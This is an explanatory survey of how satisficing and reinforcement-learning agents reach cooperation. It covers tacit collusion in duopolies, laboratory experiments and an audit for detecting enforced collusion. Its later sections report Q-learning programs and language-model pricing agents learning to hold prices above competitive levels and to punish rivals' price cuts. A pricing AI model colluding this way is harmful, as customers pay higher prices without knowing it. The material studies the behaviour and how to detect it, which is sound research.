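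How long the players take to reach mutual cooperation depends heavily on l. In Izquierdo and colleagues' simulations with l at 0.5, both players were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With l at 1/16, the probability of cooperating was still near 37 percent in most runs after more than two million rounds. In theory the players would eventually settle on mutual cooperation, but a real market wouldn't last that long. So changing actions quickly helps players reach cooperation in this model, whereas in Ray and colleagues' model it helps if they change their aspirations slowly.

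According to Macy and Flache, stochastic collusion works only within a narrow range of aspirations. In their example, it can't work reliably below 1, where mutual defection also satisfies both players, or above 3, where mutual cooperation satisfies neither. Aspirations just inside those limits also work poorly. With an aspiration of 1.2, the average changes move the players towards a point where both cooperate in only about 5 percent of rounds, so a long run of cooperation rarely starts. With an aspiration of 2.8, they both cooperate in about 17 percent of rounds, but s is only 0.07 when they do, so they learn very little from each success.

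Mistakes make cooperation less stable. Izquierdo and colleagues had players occasionally choose the wrong action, and even one mistake in a thousand sometimes broke up long stretches of cooperation. With l at 0.5 the players soon returned to cooperating, but with l at 0.25 they usually took much longer. In another test, the players had an aspiration of 0.5 and started with a 90 percent chance of cooperating. Without mistakes, about 70 percent of runs ended in cooperation. With rare mistakes, the simulations suggested that only mutual defection would last.

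Evidence about real players is mixed. Izquierdo and colleagues consider this kind of learning most plausible for people who see only their own payoffs and may not realise they are in a game. They also note that many people learn to cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, although most models of this kind used in experiments had predicted otherwise. Ido Erev and Alvin Roth found that the models did better when players could learn whole strategies, such as copying the other player's last move, as well as single actions.

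### An algorithm for more players and more choices

A software agent usually has more than two actions to choose from. Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, adapted Ray and colleagues' rule to a game with N players, each of whom divides M units between a private goal and a group goal. If player i gives u_i units to the group, its payoff is

R_i = [average contribution − k · u_i] / [M · (1 − k)],

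where k is between 1/N and 1. Everyone gets 1 if all players give everything, and 0 if nobody gives anything. But each player always does better by giving less. With three players, two units each and k at 0.5, a player that gives everything while the others give nothing gets −1/3, and one that gives nothing while the others give everything gets 4/3.

Their algorithm repeats the last action if its payoff was at least the aspiration. Otherwise, it picks one of the M + 1 possible contributions with equal probability. It then updates the aspiration with the formula given earlier.

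The agents start with aspirations higher than they can all get, such as 1.5 or 2. At first nothing satisfies them, so they try contributions at random and their aspirations fall. Once an agent's aspiration is low enough, it may be satisfied while exploiting another, but this rarely lasts, because the exploited agent keeps changing its contribution. If all the agents happen to contribute everything once their aspirations have fallen to about 1, they each get 1 and stop changing their contributions. When aspirations fall slowly, the agents have more time to reach this outcome before they would accept a worse one.

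In 500 simulated games between two such agents, with k at 0.6 and λ at 0.95 or 0.99, average payoffs were close to the maximum of 1 when there were few possible contributions. Payoffs fell somewhat as M rose to 20, mainly because the agents settled for good outcomes rather than the best ones. Ordinary Q-learning usually ended with nobody contributing, and only occasionally with full cooperation. Stimpson and Goodrich also tested agents that predict what others will do and usually choose the best response. Prediction doesn't help here because the gain from giving less is the same whatever the others do.

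The number of players mattered much more. With ten agents and a moderate number of possible contributions, average payoffs fell towards 0.5. That is also what agents get by choosing at random all the time, as Stimpson and Goodrich calculate in *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining?*

Bendor and colleagues expected their results to weaken in larger groups because many players have to return to cooperation together after a defection, and one player's defection has less effect on each of the others. They conclude that play must end in a Nash equilibrium if there are so many players that no individual matters. The number of neighbours can matter in a similar way on a network. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* reports that simulated Bush–Mosteller players benefited from having fixed neighbours only if the benefit of cooperating was large relative to both the payoff a cooperator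 gave up and the number of neighbours.

### Can selfish players exploit the algorithm?

If the other players never contribute, the best response is to give nothing. Stimpson and Goodrich prove that their agent will find this response with probability as close to 1 as the designer wants, if its starting aspiration is at least 0 and λ is high enough.

For a while after the aspiration falls below 0, giving nothing is the only choice that meets it. This period lasts at least

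T = log_λ[(M − 1)/M] − 1

rounds. The agent picks a contribution at random in each of them, so its chance of finding the best response is at least 1 − [M/(M + 1)]^T. With M at 10 and λ at 0.99, T is about 9.5 and the guaranteed chance is only about 60 percent. Raising λ to 0.999 raises it to more than 99.99 percent, but the agent then takes about ten times as long to settle. If the agent does miss the best response, it may give a little to players who give nothing back for as long as the game lasts.

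The starting aspiration matters for the same reason. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that starts with an aspiration of 0 and cooperates first will accept a payoff of 0 from a constant defector forever. High starting aspirations also help players cooperate. *Satisficing leads to cooperation in mutual interests games* (Pazgal, 1997) showed that when one outcome is best for everybody, players with high enough starting aspirations almost always reach that outcome, under certain assumptions about random mistakes. *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found that different starting aspirations led to different outcomes in simulations of a prisoner's dilemma between neighbours, even though aspirations later changed with experience.

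The proof doesn't apply to opponents that change their behaviour. Stimpson and Goodrich argue that a single clever opponent is unlikely to exploit the agent for long, because the agent stops cooperating once its payoff drops below its aspiration. They concede that a coalition of clever opponents could manipulate the agent.

Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, show that the algorithm can't guarantee safety in every game against every opponent. Their remedy, SALT, occasionally resets the aspiration to a level that could bring high payoffs, judging from experience. They prove that, with high probability, its long-run average payoff will be close to or above the most an agent could guarantee itself by repeating one action, whatever the others do. When SALT agents play each other, they also reach nearly efficient outcomes in most games, and their starting aspirations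 no longer matter.

### When cooperation is unwelcome

Most of these researchers treat cooperation as a success. Stimpson and Goodrich were thinking of robots that need the same resource and all suffer if each tries to dominate it. If those robots learn to take turns, their cooperation need not harm anyone outside the group.

Bendor and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to two identical firms that each choose how much to produce, and that such firms could reach "collusive outcomes without any explicit coordination". Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are the only sellers of a good, and cooperating means keeping the price high. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises their combined profit from 2 to 6, but their customers pay more. The outcome is still Pareto efficient in the theorem's sense, because the theorem counts only the two players'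 payoffs.

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* presents research on how agents learn to cooperate, in its introduction, as both a guide for designing cooperative machines and background for laws against pricing algorithms that learn to collude at consumers' expense. An agent that follows the keep-or-change rule sees only its own payoff, so it can't distinguish beneficial cooperation from collusion that harms consumers.

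## How can profit targets lead competing agents to high prices?

In a Cournot duopoly, two firms make the same good, and each chooses how much to produce without seeing the other's choice. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 24 minus the firms' total output. If its rival makes q units, a firm earns most by making (24 − q)/2. The Nash equilibrium is for both to make 8, since 8 is the best response to 8. The price is then 8, and each firm earns 64.

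The firms would earn more if both produced less. Their combined profit is highest at a total output of 12. If each produces 6, the price is 12 and each earns 72. But either firm could then earn 81 by raising its own output to 9, which would lower the price to 9 and reduce its rival's profit to 54.

Customers lose more from the higher price than the firms gain. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, is half the square of total output in this market. When output drops from 16 to 12, it falls from 128 to 72, so customers lose 56, while the firms gain only 16. The other 40 is lost to everyone because four units that buyers wanted are no longer made.

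### How the target changes the outcome

Suppose each firm follows the keep-or-change rule from the previous section and can make only 6 or 8 units. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns 72 if both make 6 and 64 if both make 8. If one makes 8 and the other makes 6, the first earns 80 and the second earns 60. As before, two firms with a target between 64 and 72 soon make 6 each. If their target is lower and both start at 8, they stay there.

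If the firms can produce any quantity, the profit target limits how low the price can be when both are satisfied. Two firms that each have a target of a must together earn at least 2a to be satisfied, so their total output can't be more than 12 + √(144 − 2a).

| Target of each firm | Largest total output that satisfies both | Lowest price | Consumer surplus at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 18 | 6 | 162 |
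| 64 | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| 70 | 14 | 10 | 98 |
| 72 | 12 | 12 | 72 |
| Above 72 | None | – | – |

At a target of 64 or less, the competitive outcome satisfies both firms. At targets between 64 and 72, only outcomes with lower total output satisfy both. A small change in the target can have a large effect on customers. Raising the target by about 9 percent, from 64 to 70, raises the lowest price that satisfies both firms by 25 percent.

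A low target doesn't make firms compete, though. Two firms with a target of 50 that start at 6 units each will stay there, so the price customers pay depends on where the firms began.

With a target of 70, a firm can't keep the gain from overproducing for long, just as a lone defector couldn't in the previous section. If firm A raises its output from 6 to 9, firm B can't earn more than about 56, so it keeps changing its output. Once B makes 8 units or more, A misses the target too.

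### A target set by the rest of the economy

A firm that has always earned 64 has no obvious reason to aim for 70. Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, suggests that the capital market could give it one. If a firm earns less than firms elsewhere, its shareholders may replace the managers, another firm may buy it, or it may go bankrupt. Managers therefore have to aim for at least the average profit in the economy.

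His model economy has a very large number of identical duopolies, and each firm always faces the same rival. All firms share a target. In the long run the target is at least as high as the average profit, but it is never higher than each firm's profit at the joint maximum, which is 72 in the duopoly example. A firm that meets the target keeps its output. A firm that falls short tries another, and every possible output has at least a small fixed chance, γ, of being the one it picks. Dixon proves that the whole economy then moves to the joint maximum, as long as some duopolies reach it at some point. The argument has three steps:

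1. Duopolies in which both firms make 6 never change. Each firm earns 72, so it always meets the target. Other duopolies can join this group and none leave it, so its share of the economy can only grow.
2. A duopoly with a dissatisfied firm always has a chance of joining the group. The dissatisfied firm may happen to match its rival's output. If both then fall short, they both pick 6 with a probability of at least γ². If a sizeable share of duopolies stayed dissatisfied forever, more of them would eventually join the group than the economy contains. That share must therefore shrink to zero.
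3. In the long run, then, almost every firm earns at least the average. This is possible only if almost all of them earn the same amount. Some of them earn 72, so the rest must too.

For example, if a quarter of the duopolies are at the joint maximum and the rest are competitive, the average profit is 66. Firms earning 64 now fall 2 short of that average and start to experiment, although nothing in their own market has changed.

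Dixon simulated this with a game equivalent to the duopoly example, in which each firm could choose from 21 outputs. Average profit rose to the joint maximum, but with sharp drops on the way. Whenever the average rose above what firms in one type of duopoly were earning, all those firms started experimenting at once, and most earned less for a while. Early on, more duopolies were at the competitive outcome than at the joint maximum, because the average was still low enough for competitive firms to be satisfied. The move to the joint maximum was also slow, because when both firms in a duopoly picked outputs at random, they had a 1 in 441 chance of reaching it.

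### Which assumptions matter most

The drift may never start unless some duopolies are at the joint maximum at some point. If every duopoly begins with both firms making 8, every firm earns exactly the average, so nobody experiments and the price stays at 8 forever. Comparing profits across the economy can spread high prices from one market to others, but here no market has high prices to begin with.

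The result also depends heavily on firms insisting on the full average profit. In the duopoly example, the competitive profit is only 11 percent below the joint maximum. If firms were content with 12 percent less than the average, a competitive duopoly could survive even if all the others were at the joint maximum. The target can't be too high either. If firms aspired to the highest profit any firm had earned, such as the 81 from overproducing, the two firms in a duopoly could never both reach it.

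Another strong assumption is that firms are identical. Suppose one firm in each duopoly has a fixed cost of 4. When both firms make 6 units, they earn 72 and 68, so the weaker firm falls short of the average of 70 and changes its output. Dixon restores the result for a similar case by giving weaker firms a lower target, but some economies that start out competitive then stay competitive.

He also assumes that the firms can maximise their combined profit while earning equal amounts. This is true in the duopoly example, but not in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. The players then average 3 when one exploits the other, which is more than they get by both cooperating. If dissatisfied players choose at random, in the long run only one pair in eight is cooperating at any time.

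The assumption about experimenting looks weaker. If dissatisfied firms always chose the best response to their rival, no duopoly in the version with outputs of 6 and 8 would ever move to 6 each, because 8 is always the best response. Dixon points out that even a tiny chance of choosing something else restores the result, but the move to 6 each would then be extremely slow. If each firm picks 6 by mistake one time in a hundred, both do so at once only one time in ten thousand. The theorem sets no limit on how long the move takes, and a real market may change before it happens.

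Dixon left open what happens with more than two firms per market or when new firms can enter. Entry could matter a lot, because a profit of 72 when others earn 64 gives firms a reason to enter.

In *Aspiration-Based Learning Shaped by Sharing Mechanism and Its Applications*, Siallagan (2013) considers it naive to use the average profit as every firm's target. In his model, each firm has its own target and adjusts it after learning the other firms' targets. Simulations ended at the Nash equilibrium when firms had many outputs to choose from, and in collusion when they had few outputs and high initial targets, possibly because two dissatisfied firms with few options are likely to find the joint maximum before their targets fall. If each firm can make only 6 or 8 units, they have a one in four chance of finding it each time they both choose at random, compared with one in 441 in Dixon's simulation.

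### Copying the most profitable rival

Firms that watch each other's profits can also end up with very low prices. In 1997 Fernando Vega-Redondo analysed firms that, apart from rare mistakes, copy the output of whichever firm in their market earned the most. Both firms in a duopoly sell at the same price, so the one that produces more earns more as long as the price is above cost. If one produces 8 units and the other 6, they earn 80 and 60, and the second firm raises its output to 8. If one then tries 10, the price falls to 6 and the firms earn 60 and 48. The firm that raised its output earns less than before but still more than its rival, so the rival copies it. This continues until each firm produces 12 and the price is zero.

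The outcome therefore depends on the comparison firms make. Armstrong and Huck (2010), in *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms*, also describe a model by Karl Schlag in which firms copy the best performer in another market, where a large output hasn't hurt their own sales. These firms move towards the Nash equilibrium. In the duopoly example, the three rules would lead to these results:

| What each firm does | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
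|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the most profitable firm in its own market | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the most profitable firm in other markets | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Experiments if it earns less than the economy's average | 6 | 12 | 72 |

Armstrong and Huck note that firms reach the same outcome by copying rivals as by trying to earn more than them. In the duopoly example, if the firms make q1 and q2, the first firm's profit exceeds the second's by (24 − q1 − q2)(q1 − q2). This difference is highest when q1 is 12, whatever q2 is. A principal who tells an agent to beat its competitor is therefore asking for the lowest possible price, while one who asks for a profit of 70 can be satisfied only if the competitor also restricts its output. Armstrong and Huck think it is realistic that firms want to beat their rivals, partly because many managers' pay depends on how their company does compared with its industry.

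### From imitation to collusion in 1,200 rounds

Laboratory experiments lasting 40 to 60 rounds had broadly supported Vega-Redondo's prediction. When participants could see their rivals' outputs and profits but knew little about demand, they often produced more than in the Nash equilibrium.

Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, ran the game for much longer. In groups of two or three, 72 students played 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. After each round, they saw everyone's output and profit, but nobody told them how profits depended on output. Students changed partners after 400 and 800 rounds. The demand curve differed from the one in the duopoly example, so the first three rows of the table give the benchmarks for this game.

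| | Output per player, groups of two | Output per player, groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Price equals cost | 6 | 4 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 2.67 |
| Joint maximum | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Median, rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Median, rounds 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| Median, rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Median, rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |

The first 50 rounds looked like the earlier experiments. Output then fell past the Nash level, and most pairs ended up close to the joint maximum. Mean output in pairs was still 1.34 in the last 400 rounds, so some pairs did not get that close. Output in groups of three also fell, but less far. This fits the broader evidence surveyed by Armstrong and Huck, who report that tacit collusion is common in experiments with two firms and rare with three or more.

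At first, the students mostly copied whoever had earned the most. Later they moved their output towards what the others had just produced, regardless of who had earned more. When one student raised output, the others soon followed. Some students also used a rule that Friedman and colleagues call "win-continue, lose-reverse", where a player keeps moving its output in the same direction while its profit rises and reverses direction when its profit falls. This rule resembles satisficing with the previous round's profit as the target.

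The outcome of that rule depends on whether the firms move at the same time. Suppose both firms in the duopoly example make 8 units and cut output by 1 together. Each firm's profit rises from 64 to 70, so both cut again and reach 72. A third cut lowers profits to 70, so they start raising output again. But if one firm cuts to 7 while the other stays at 8, its profit falls to 63 and it returns to 8. In theory, firms that use this rule therefore settle near the joint maximum if they move together and at the Nash equilibrium if they take turns.

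The students didn't need to understand the game to collude. None of the 24 who took a paid quiz after some of the sessions knew that producing more than the Nash output would lower their profit if the others kept to it. They did know that overproducing is profitable when others restrict their output, and collusion broke down in the last few rounds. The number of rounds seems to have mattered more than the time to think. The first 50 rounds took less than four minutes, compared with over an hour in earlier studies, and gave similar results. Software that changes prices every few seconds could therefore get through the competitive phase quickly if it learns in a similar way.

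Friedman and colleagues suspect that the students stopped imitating because they were unhappy with their low profits. But the researchers didn't ask anyone about profit targets, so the experiment shows that pairs can learn to collude but doesn't show that targets are the reason. What players can observe may also matter less in pairs than in larger groups. In *An individual evolutionary learning model meets Cournot*, Arifovic, Diao and Hanaki (2025) found that more detailed feedback affected behaviour in groups of three and four, but not in groups of two.

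### Do people with profit targets hold back output?

Two experiments tested targets more directly. In *Learning to collude*, Dixon, Sbriglia and Somma (2006) tested the idea that firms compare their profits with the average. They ran ten sessions at the University of York, each with nine or ten students, using the same demand as in the duopoly example. Participants chose one of six rules for setting output, such as always producing 8 units, giving the best response to the rival, or matching the rival's output. On each "day", everyone played against everyone else, then saw their own total profit and the average. Most sessions lasted about 80 days.

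On the researchers' scale, the competitive profit was 576 and the joint maximum was 648. Average profit over the last ten days ranged from 565 to 641 across the ten sessions and was at least 600 in eight of them. So most groups finished well above the competitive level, as Dixon's model predicts.

The experiment's design made collusion easier. If both players choose to match their rival, the rule doesn't determine any output, so the researchers gave both of them the joint-maximum profit. This made collusion a Nash equilibrium, which it isn't in the ordinary duopoly, where either firm could gain by raising its output to 9. The sessions therefore show people choosing the equilibrium with the highest joint profit, which is easier than holding back when each could gain by producing more.

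Dixon and colleagues also found no link between aspirations and collusion. They looked at 17 participants from two sessions, one that ended near the competitive outcome and one that ended in collusion, and tried to measure whether each person reacted more to being below the average or to a fall in their own profit. By this measure, comparison with the average mattered more for seven of the eight people in the competitive session, but for only five of the nine in the collusive one. They concluded that aspiration learners were no more likely to end up cooperating. They acknowledge that the measure is crude. It compares how often someone was in each situation with how often they switched rules, but doesn't check whether they switched in response.

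In *Satisficing in sales competition*, a University of Innsbruck working paper, Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2009) asked 128 students in Jena to set profit targets in a duopoly game. Each student played 24 rounds, with a new, randomly chosen rival each time. Demand could be weak, medium or strong, and medium demand was the same as in the duopoly example. For each level, participants chose an output, predicted their rival's output and named a profit that would satisfy them. They earned more for accurate predictions and for targets they reached.

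For the first 12 rounds, a program checked whether each participant's target was achievable given their own output and prediction. If it wasn't, they had to change something. About two thirds of the changes were to the target, and only about a sixth were to output. In the last 12 rounds, participants could ignore the warning and usually did, but those who made changes still mostly adjusted their targets.

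With medium demand, the average target rose from 55.4 in the first half to 70.6 in the second, probably in part because the program no longer required targets to be achievable. The higher targets didn't lead people to produce less. Average output rose from 8.29 to 8.47, slightly above the Nash level. Two firms that each make 8.47 units earn only about 60, so many of these targets were unachievable at that output.

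This is evidence against the idea that ambitious targets are enough to raise prices, but it isn't a fair test of Dixon's model. Berninghaus and colleagues changed the pairs every round to prevent tacit collusion, so nobody could benefit later from a rival's reaction. The result does show that the model depends on firms changing their output, rather than their target, when they fall short. People usually found it easier to lower the target. A software agent can't do that if its principal has fixed the target at 70, so it would have to keep changing its output.

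## How can one tell whether high prices are collusion?

Suppose both firms in the duopoly example make 6 units and sell them at 12. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Each firm always makes 6 units, whatever the other does.
- Each firm has a profit target of 70 and is satisfied with the 72 it earns.
- Each firm would earn more by making 9 units, but expects its rival to respond by making 8 units from then on.

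Customers pay the same price in all three cases, but only the firms in the last case are tacitly colluding. A record of past prices can't distinguish the cases because it doesn't show how a firm would have responded if a rival had undercut it.

### How patient colluding firms have to be

Suppose each firm threatens to go back to 8 units forever if the other makes more than 6. The threat is credible because 8 is the best response to 8. Let d be the discount factor. A firm that keeps making 6 units earns 72 every round, which is worth 72/(1 − d) in total. A firm that undercuts earns 81 once and 64 in every later round. It prefers to keep colluding if

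72 / (1 − d) ≥ 81 + 64d / (1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 72 ≥ 81 − 17d, so d must be at least 9/17, or about 0.53. The 9 is what a firm gains by undercutting once, and the 17 is the profit from undercutting minus the competitive profit.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use the same formula in a pricing model. They prove that firms need more patience to sustain a higher price, or when a rival is less likely to notice an undercut. In the duopoly example, the thresholds are:

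| Version of the example | Lowest discount factor that sustains collusion |
|---|---|
| Two firms make 6 units each | 0.53 |
| Two firms make 7 units each | 0.27 |
| Two firms make 6 units each, but notice an undercut only half the time | 0.69 |
| Three firms make 4 units each | 0.57 |

At 7 units each, the firms each earn 70, and the best undercut earns 72.25, so a firm has little temptation to undercut. If a rival notices an undercut with probability r, the threshold is 9/(9 + 8r).

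Real firms will usually be patient enough to pass this test. A firm that sets prices daily and could earn 10 percent a year on its money has a discount factor of about 0.9997 per day. But making 8 units each is also an equilibrium, however patient the firms are, so patience makes collusion possible without making it certain, and one can tell whether the firms collude only from their behaviour.

### Programs that learned to punish

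Much of the current research starts from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, in which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices against each other. Each unit cost the seller 1, and customers shifted gradually towards the cheaper seller as the price gap grew. With two sellers, the competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would have charged about 1.92. The programs were not told to collude and could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to punish price cuts with low prices, and the punishment faded over several periods.

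Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the experiment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* Their programs' profits were 86 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first program lost money overall.

This kind of learning is slow. Tran and Yu trained similar programs for three million periods, which would take almost six years if a firm changed its price every minute. Researchers also disagree about how often such programs really collude, because flaws in the learning process can raise prices too.

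Tran and Yu found such a flaw when they had Q-learning programs trade an asset. Two traders know what the asset is worth, but large orders move the price against them, so both would earn more if both ordered less. The programs' orders ended up most of the way from the competitive size to the size a cartel would choose. Yet neither program reacted when the other ordered more, and ordering more was profitable. Random trades by other people had made large orders look bad early on, so the programs had stopped trying them. Programs that maximized only the current period's profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, ordered even less.

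### Language models with ordinary instructions

Language models can set prices without this long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. Each agent received both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Neither agent was given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program.

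The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The "profit prompt" added that the agent shouldn't do anything that undermined profitability, and the "undercutting prompt" added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods with the undercutting prompt and were substantially higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price. When a firm with one prompt competed against a firm with the other, the firm with the undercutting prompt earned more.

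A newer model behaved similarly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with the profit prompt and found an average price of 1.79 and a median of 1.72. Each firm earned 27.2 per period on average, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.75 under a monopoly.

According to the formula above, less patient firms should find it harder to collude. When the researchers changed the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is better than later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69. But the new wording didn't say how much better, so an agent could follow it and still be patient enough to collude.

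Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of the monopolist's markup over cost. Inserting a plan to undercut lowered the price by about as much.

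So the notes have a small effect on prices. They don't show that a price cut would have led to a price war, since an agent may expect a punishment that its rival would never carry out.

The researchers also looked for punishment in the price records. An agent lowered its next price by about 0.10 for each 1.00 that its rival's price had fallen with the profit prompt, and by about 0.02 with the undercutting prompt. They consider this consistent with rewards and punishments. But in this market, even a firm that cares only about today's profit should lower its price when its rival does. Tran and Yu calculate that such a firm would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each 1.00 that its rival cut. They also found a positive link of 0.21 between the prices when they told the model gpt-oss-20b to consider only the current period. A positive link is therefore weak evidence of punishment.

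### Do high prices survive when the agents differ?

The two agents in these experiments usually ran on the same model with the same prompt, while competing firms may choose different ones. Keppo and colleagues varied the agents one feature at a time, using an open model from DeepSeek in a market with the same demand. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, 0.95 for a "patient" agent and 0 for a "myopic" one. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 periods.

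| Agents | Average price | Increase over 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two myopic | 1.47 | About 0% |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one doesn't | 1.58 | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
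| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% |

Prices fell when the agents differed in patience, data or type of algorithm. They barely fell when the agents differed in model size, though the agents took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

Both the 10 percent increase with one myopic agent and the fall in prices with more firms are hard to interpret. In theory, a myopic agent can't collude, because it ignores future punishment. In one typical run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic one about 1.60. A seller maximizing only today's profit would respond to 1.65 by charging about 1.55, so much of the myopic agent's increase over 1.47 would have happened without any collusion.

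All the percentages compare prices with the competitive price for two firms. If the larger markets used the same demand settings, the competitive price would be about 1.37 with three firms, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. On that assumption, prices were about 23 percent above the competitive level with four firms and 15 percent above it with five, so adding firms moved prices toward the competitive level less than the table suggests. The five firms never settled on a common price, so the price given for them is the lowest that any of them charged in the final period.

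Keppo and colleagues didn't try to find out why the agents charged high prices. They argue that customers suffer from the prices themselves, and that authorities can't read the minds of human executives either. That is a good reason to measure prices, but the cause still affects what an authority should do, because breaking up a pattern of threats won't help if each agent is misreading the market.

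### An audit that forces a firm to undercut

Tran and Yu therefore designed an audit that tests how a firm responds when its rival undercuts it. They copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes, and force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period. Then they let both markets continue and compare the rival's prices in the two. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the researchers force one in the copy down to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, so its response is 1 per unit of the cut.

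Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers use the same random numbers in both markets. When they copied a market without forcing a price cut, the rival's choices in the two markets matched 94 to 98 percent of the time for models they ran themselves, but only 23 to 45 percent of the time for a model they reached through OpenAI's servers. The results for OpenAI's models are therefore noisier.

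Tran and Yu count a firm's response as enforcement if the firm cuts its price more than a rival that only maximises its current profit would, and if the cut leaves the firm itself worse off. They usually add up the firm's gains and losses over the period of the cut and the next four to eight periods.

The audit has three other parts. One is a set of placebos, agents with no reason to collude, such as a trader with no rival or one that cares only about the current period. If a placebo behaves like the agent under test, collusion is a poor explanation for that behavior.

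Another test is to multiply all the money amounts by ten. Firms that respond to the market should then multiply their prices by ten too. One agent the researchers trained instead always charged its cost plus 0.50. This was close to the competitive markup of 0.47, but after the change the competitive markup was 4.73 and the agent still added 0.50. It was following a fixed rule that happened to suit the original market.

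The researchers also ran the audit on known punishers to check that it detects them. They told one model to hold the monopoly price and answer any price cut by charging the competitive price for a period. It reacted strongly to a cut, and the cut lost money. The audit missed the punishment in one version of the trading market, where agents saw only the total of all orders and had instructions to punish unusually large totals. Random orders set off so many punishments that the response to real undercutting didn't stand out.

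### What the audit found in prompted models

Among nine language models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished. Tran and Yu used their own prompt with six open models, one of them in two versions, and got prices ranging from slightly above the competitive level to well above the monopoly level. When the money amounts were ten times larger, six of the seven sets of prices shifted relative to the market, which suggests that the agents were partly reacting to the size of the numbers.

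GPT-5.2 matched a 10 percent price cut in full, while a seller that only maximised its current profit would have matched 37 percent of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues had found high average prices with the same model, but they ran theirs for 300 periods. Tran and Yu stopped after 100, when prices in two runs were still falling.

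The models' writing was a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses. The open models did so in up to 16 percent, but none retaliated. These results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026, because the researchers didn't test other companies' leading models or agents with tools.

### Agents trained against different rivals

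A firm could also train its pricing agent by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned more than usual. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, this way against three kinds of rival. They then paired the trained agent with a copy of itself, as might happen if two competing firms used the same software.

| Rival during training | Price that two copies charge | Share of a 10% cut that the rival follows | Gain from the cut, as a share of one period's competitive profit |
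|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About 1.50 | 0% | −8% |
| One that copies its last price | 2.00 | 0% | +39% |
| One that often cheats | 2.00 | 100% | −18% |

The last row is from the first of nine training runs with that rival.

An agent trained against itself learned to charge a fixed 0.50 above its cost. Neither copy systematically undercut the other, so the agent had no reason to link its price to its rival's. A price cut lost money anyway, because the price was already close to the competitive level.

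An agent trained against a rival that copied its last price learned that cutting its own price was unprofitable. But this rival never cut first, so the agent never learned to respond to a cut. When two of these agents meet, both charge 2.00. Neither would respond to a cut, so either could profit by undercutting the other.

The cheating rival charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25 percent in about half of the periods. The agent learned to copy those cuts, because it sold more that way and the rival soon raised its price again. Nobody trained it to punish, but when two of these agents meet, each copies the other's cuts, which can make undercutting unprofitable. These pairs had almost the same prices and profits as the deterred pairs, and only the forced cut revealed the difference.

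This enforcement was weak. In seven of the nine runs, the two copies kept prices well above the competitive level, but a 10 percent cut lost money in only four. In the other three, the copies took turns charging the lower price. If A cuts its price to 1.80 while B charges 2.00, they swap prices in the next period and keep swapping each period after that. A gains 0.395 of a period's competitive profit when it is cheaper and loses 0.434 when B is cheaper. If this continues indefinitely, the cut loses money only when the discount factor is above 0.395/0.434, or about 0.91.

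The number of periods over which the researchers add up gains can therefore change the conclusion. With a discount factor of 0.95, an endless exchange of this kind loses 0.18, but the first nine periods produce a gain of 0.20 because A is cheaper in five of them and B in four.

In the runs with enforcement, a 2 percent price cut raised a firm's profit even when its rival matched it, while a 20 percent cut clearly lost money. Both firms were charging 2.00, more than a monopolist would, so a small matched cut could raise both firms' profits. Only four of the nine runs showed enforcement, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 14 to 79 percent.

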